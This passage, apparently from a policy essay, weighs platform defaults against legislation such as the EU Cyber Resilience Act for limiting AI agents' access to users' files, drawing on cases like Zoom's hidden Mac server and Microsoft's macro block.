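But that default did nothing for people with Windows PCs. A law can cover all vendors at once, as the British password ban did in April 2024 for every brand sold in the country. It can also bind companies that would never have acted on their own, including makers of cheap devices with no reputation to protect.

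### Precision and durability

Vendors can be far more exact than legislators. The macOS 27.3 beta has separate settings for folders and apps, and Apple can adjust them as testers complain. The CRA's 2024 wording had to suit an operating system, a toy and a smart lock. Legislators can write precise rules when a problem is simple and stable. The British regulations, for example, forbid passwords based on simple counting or public information. But engineers have not yet agreed on the right limits for an agent, so detailed rules today might require the wrong ones.

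A vendor can also undo a default more easily than legislators can change a law. Microsoft suspended the macro block in July 2022, and nobody outside the company could vote on the decision or appeal it. The EU used the Digital Omnibus to postpone important duties only days before they were due to start, but the Commission first had to publish a proposal, in November 2025, and the European Parliament and national governments had to approve it. Opponents had about eight months to argue against it, far longer than Microsoft's customers had.

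### Enforcement and accountability

A security problem revealed in 2019 drew responses from both regulators and a platform. On July 8 a security researcher revealed that the video-calling company Zoom had installed a hidden web server on Macs. The server bypassed a safeguard in Apple's Safari browser and stayed on the computer after the user deleted Zoom. On July 10 Apple removed it with a silent update that required no action from users.

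The US Federal Trade Commission announced a settlement with Zoom in November 2020, 16 months later. By then the server was long gone, and Zoom paid no fine. But the settlement also dealt with misleading claims about encryption, which Apple could not have fixed with an update. It required Zoom to run a security programme and have outsiders assess it every two years, under a 20-year order. This gave the FTC some control over Zoom's later behaviour, after Apple had already stopped the immediate danger.

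Apple's power to remove software is useful because Apple doesn't have to prove a case first, but this is also worrying if Apple makes a mistake or targets a competitor. Zoom had no hearing before Apple's update, although hardly anyone objected. A company that disagrees with a regulator can go to court, as Google did in 2026 over the order to open Android to rival assistants.

Vendors answer to authorities for some of their defaults. France fined Apple in March 2025 over the design of its tracking prompt, but that case was about harm to other businesses. If a Windows default gives agents too much access, no competitor suffers, and the user has no obvious authority to complain to. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act could change this from December 2027, because it makes a weak default a possible offence in itself.

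### The case for each lever

Supporters of platform defaults can point out that agents and attacks change quickly. Microsoft, Apple and Google can change the settings of millions of devices in one update, see what breaks, and correct it the next month. If a legislature had written detailed rules for agents in 2024, it might well have required the user's approval for every action. Vendors would then have had to keep the approval prompts, rather than replace them with a sandbox, even after studies found that people approve many harmful requests. The operating system also enforces its limits against criminals who ignore the law.

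The case for regulation rests mainly on the vendors' incentives. All three companies sell their own AI assistants, which are more useful with broad access. They can exempt those assistants from the limits they set for others, as critics accuse Apple of doing with Siri. A vendor that restricts agents before its competitors do also risks losing customers to a system that lets agents work without asking permission. If a law imposes the same limits on every vendor, none is at a disadvantage for following them. Users also cannot reward the vendor with the safer defaults if they do not know what the defaults are.

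Each argument seems right about a different part of the problem. Vendors know best how to confine an agent, but they have mixed incentives to turn confinement on.

### Requiring a safe default and leaving the design to vendors

A combined approach would require a result by law and let each vendor choose how to achieve it. The password laws worked roughly this way, since a manufacturer could print a unique password on every device or have the owner create one. For agents, the law could require newly installed programs to get the user's permission before opening personal folders. Apple could meet this rule with its existing prompts, and Microsoft with agent accounts or containers.

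The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) has the right structure for setting a safety baseline for agents. It sets a general duty, backed by large fines, and leaves the details to standards that experts can revise more easily than a law. Authorities may buy products under a false identity to test them. They can also order changes or a recall if a product follows every rule but still creates a significant risk. That power matters for agents because a new kind of attack may appear after a product has passed its assessment.

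Suppose Ana buys a new Windows PC in January 2028. If Microsoft has released Copilot Actions as a finished feature by then, the CRA requires it to have secure defaults. Microsoft may meet that requirement by leaving the feature off until she turns it on, even if one click then gives it access to all six folders. A commercial agent that she downloads must also have secure defaults, but probably only its maker will check that it does. If she installs OpenClaw and the CRA does not apply to it, only Windows limits the agent's access to her files.

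The duty on the operating system is therefore the most important one, and it is also where the CRA is weakest, because an agent could satisfy the draft standard's authorisation rule by using Ana's rights. To protect her, the standard would have to treat a program's rights separately from the user's. It could do this for all programs, as macOS does for personal folders, so Windows would not need to recognise which ones are agents. Microsoft would object that thousands of older programs rely on unrestricted access to Documents. The draft already makes an exception for backward compatibility in debugging and management interfaces, and a similar exception for files could exempt the programs that most need limits.

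The EU could strengthen the rules without passing a new law. ETSI can revise its standard, and the Commission can add agent apps to the list of important products, normally with at least 12 months' notice. Listing would subject the apps to stricter assessment, but would not by itself require manufacturers to contain anything specific. The CRA bars individual countries from adding their own security requirements for products on sale, so Germany could not require sandboxes for agents and let the rest of Europe learn from the result.

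Disclosure would be easier to improve. Under the CRA, Microsoft must document the risks it considered and how it dealt with them, and authorities can ask to see the file. Nothing requires Microsoft to publish it. Ana could learn from a short public version which folders an agent can open and which sites it can contact under the default settings. This would be close to what Lessig proposed for closed code.

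By December 11, 2030, three years after the main duties begin, the Commission must report on how the CRA is working. Microsoft and Apple will have released many versions of their systems by then, so the report's evidence on agents may be mostly about defaults they have already replaced.
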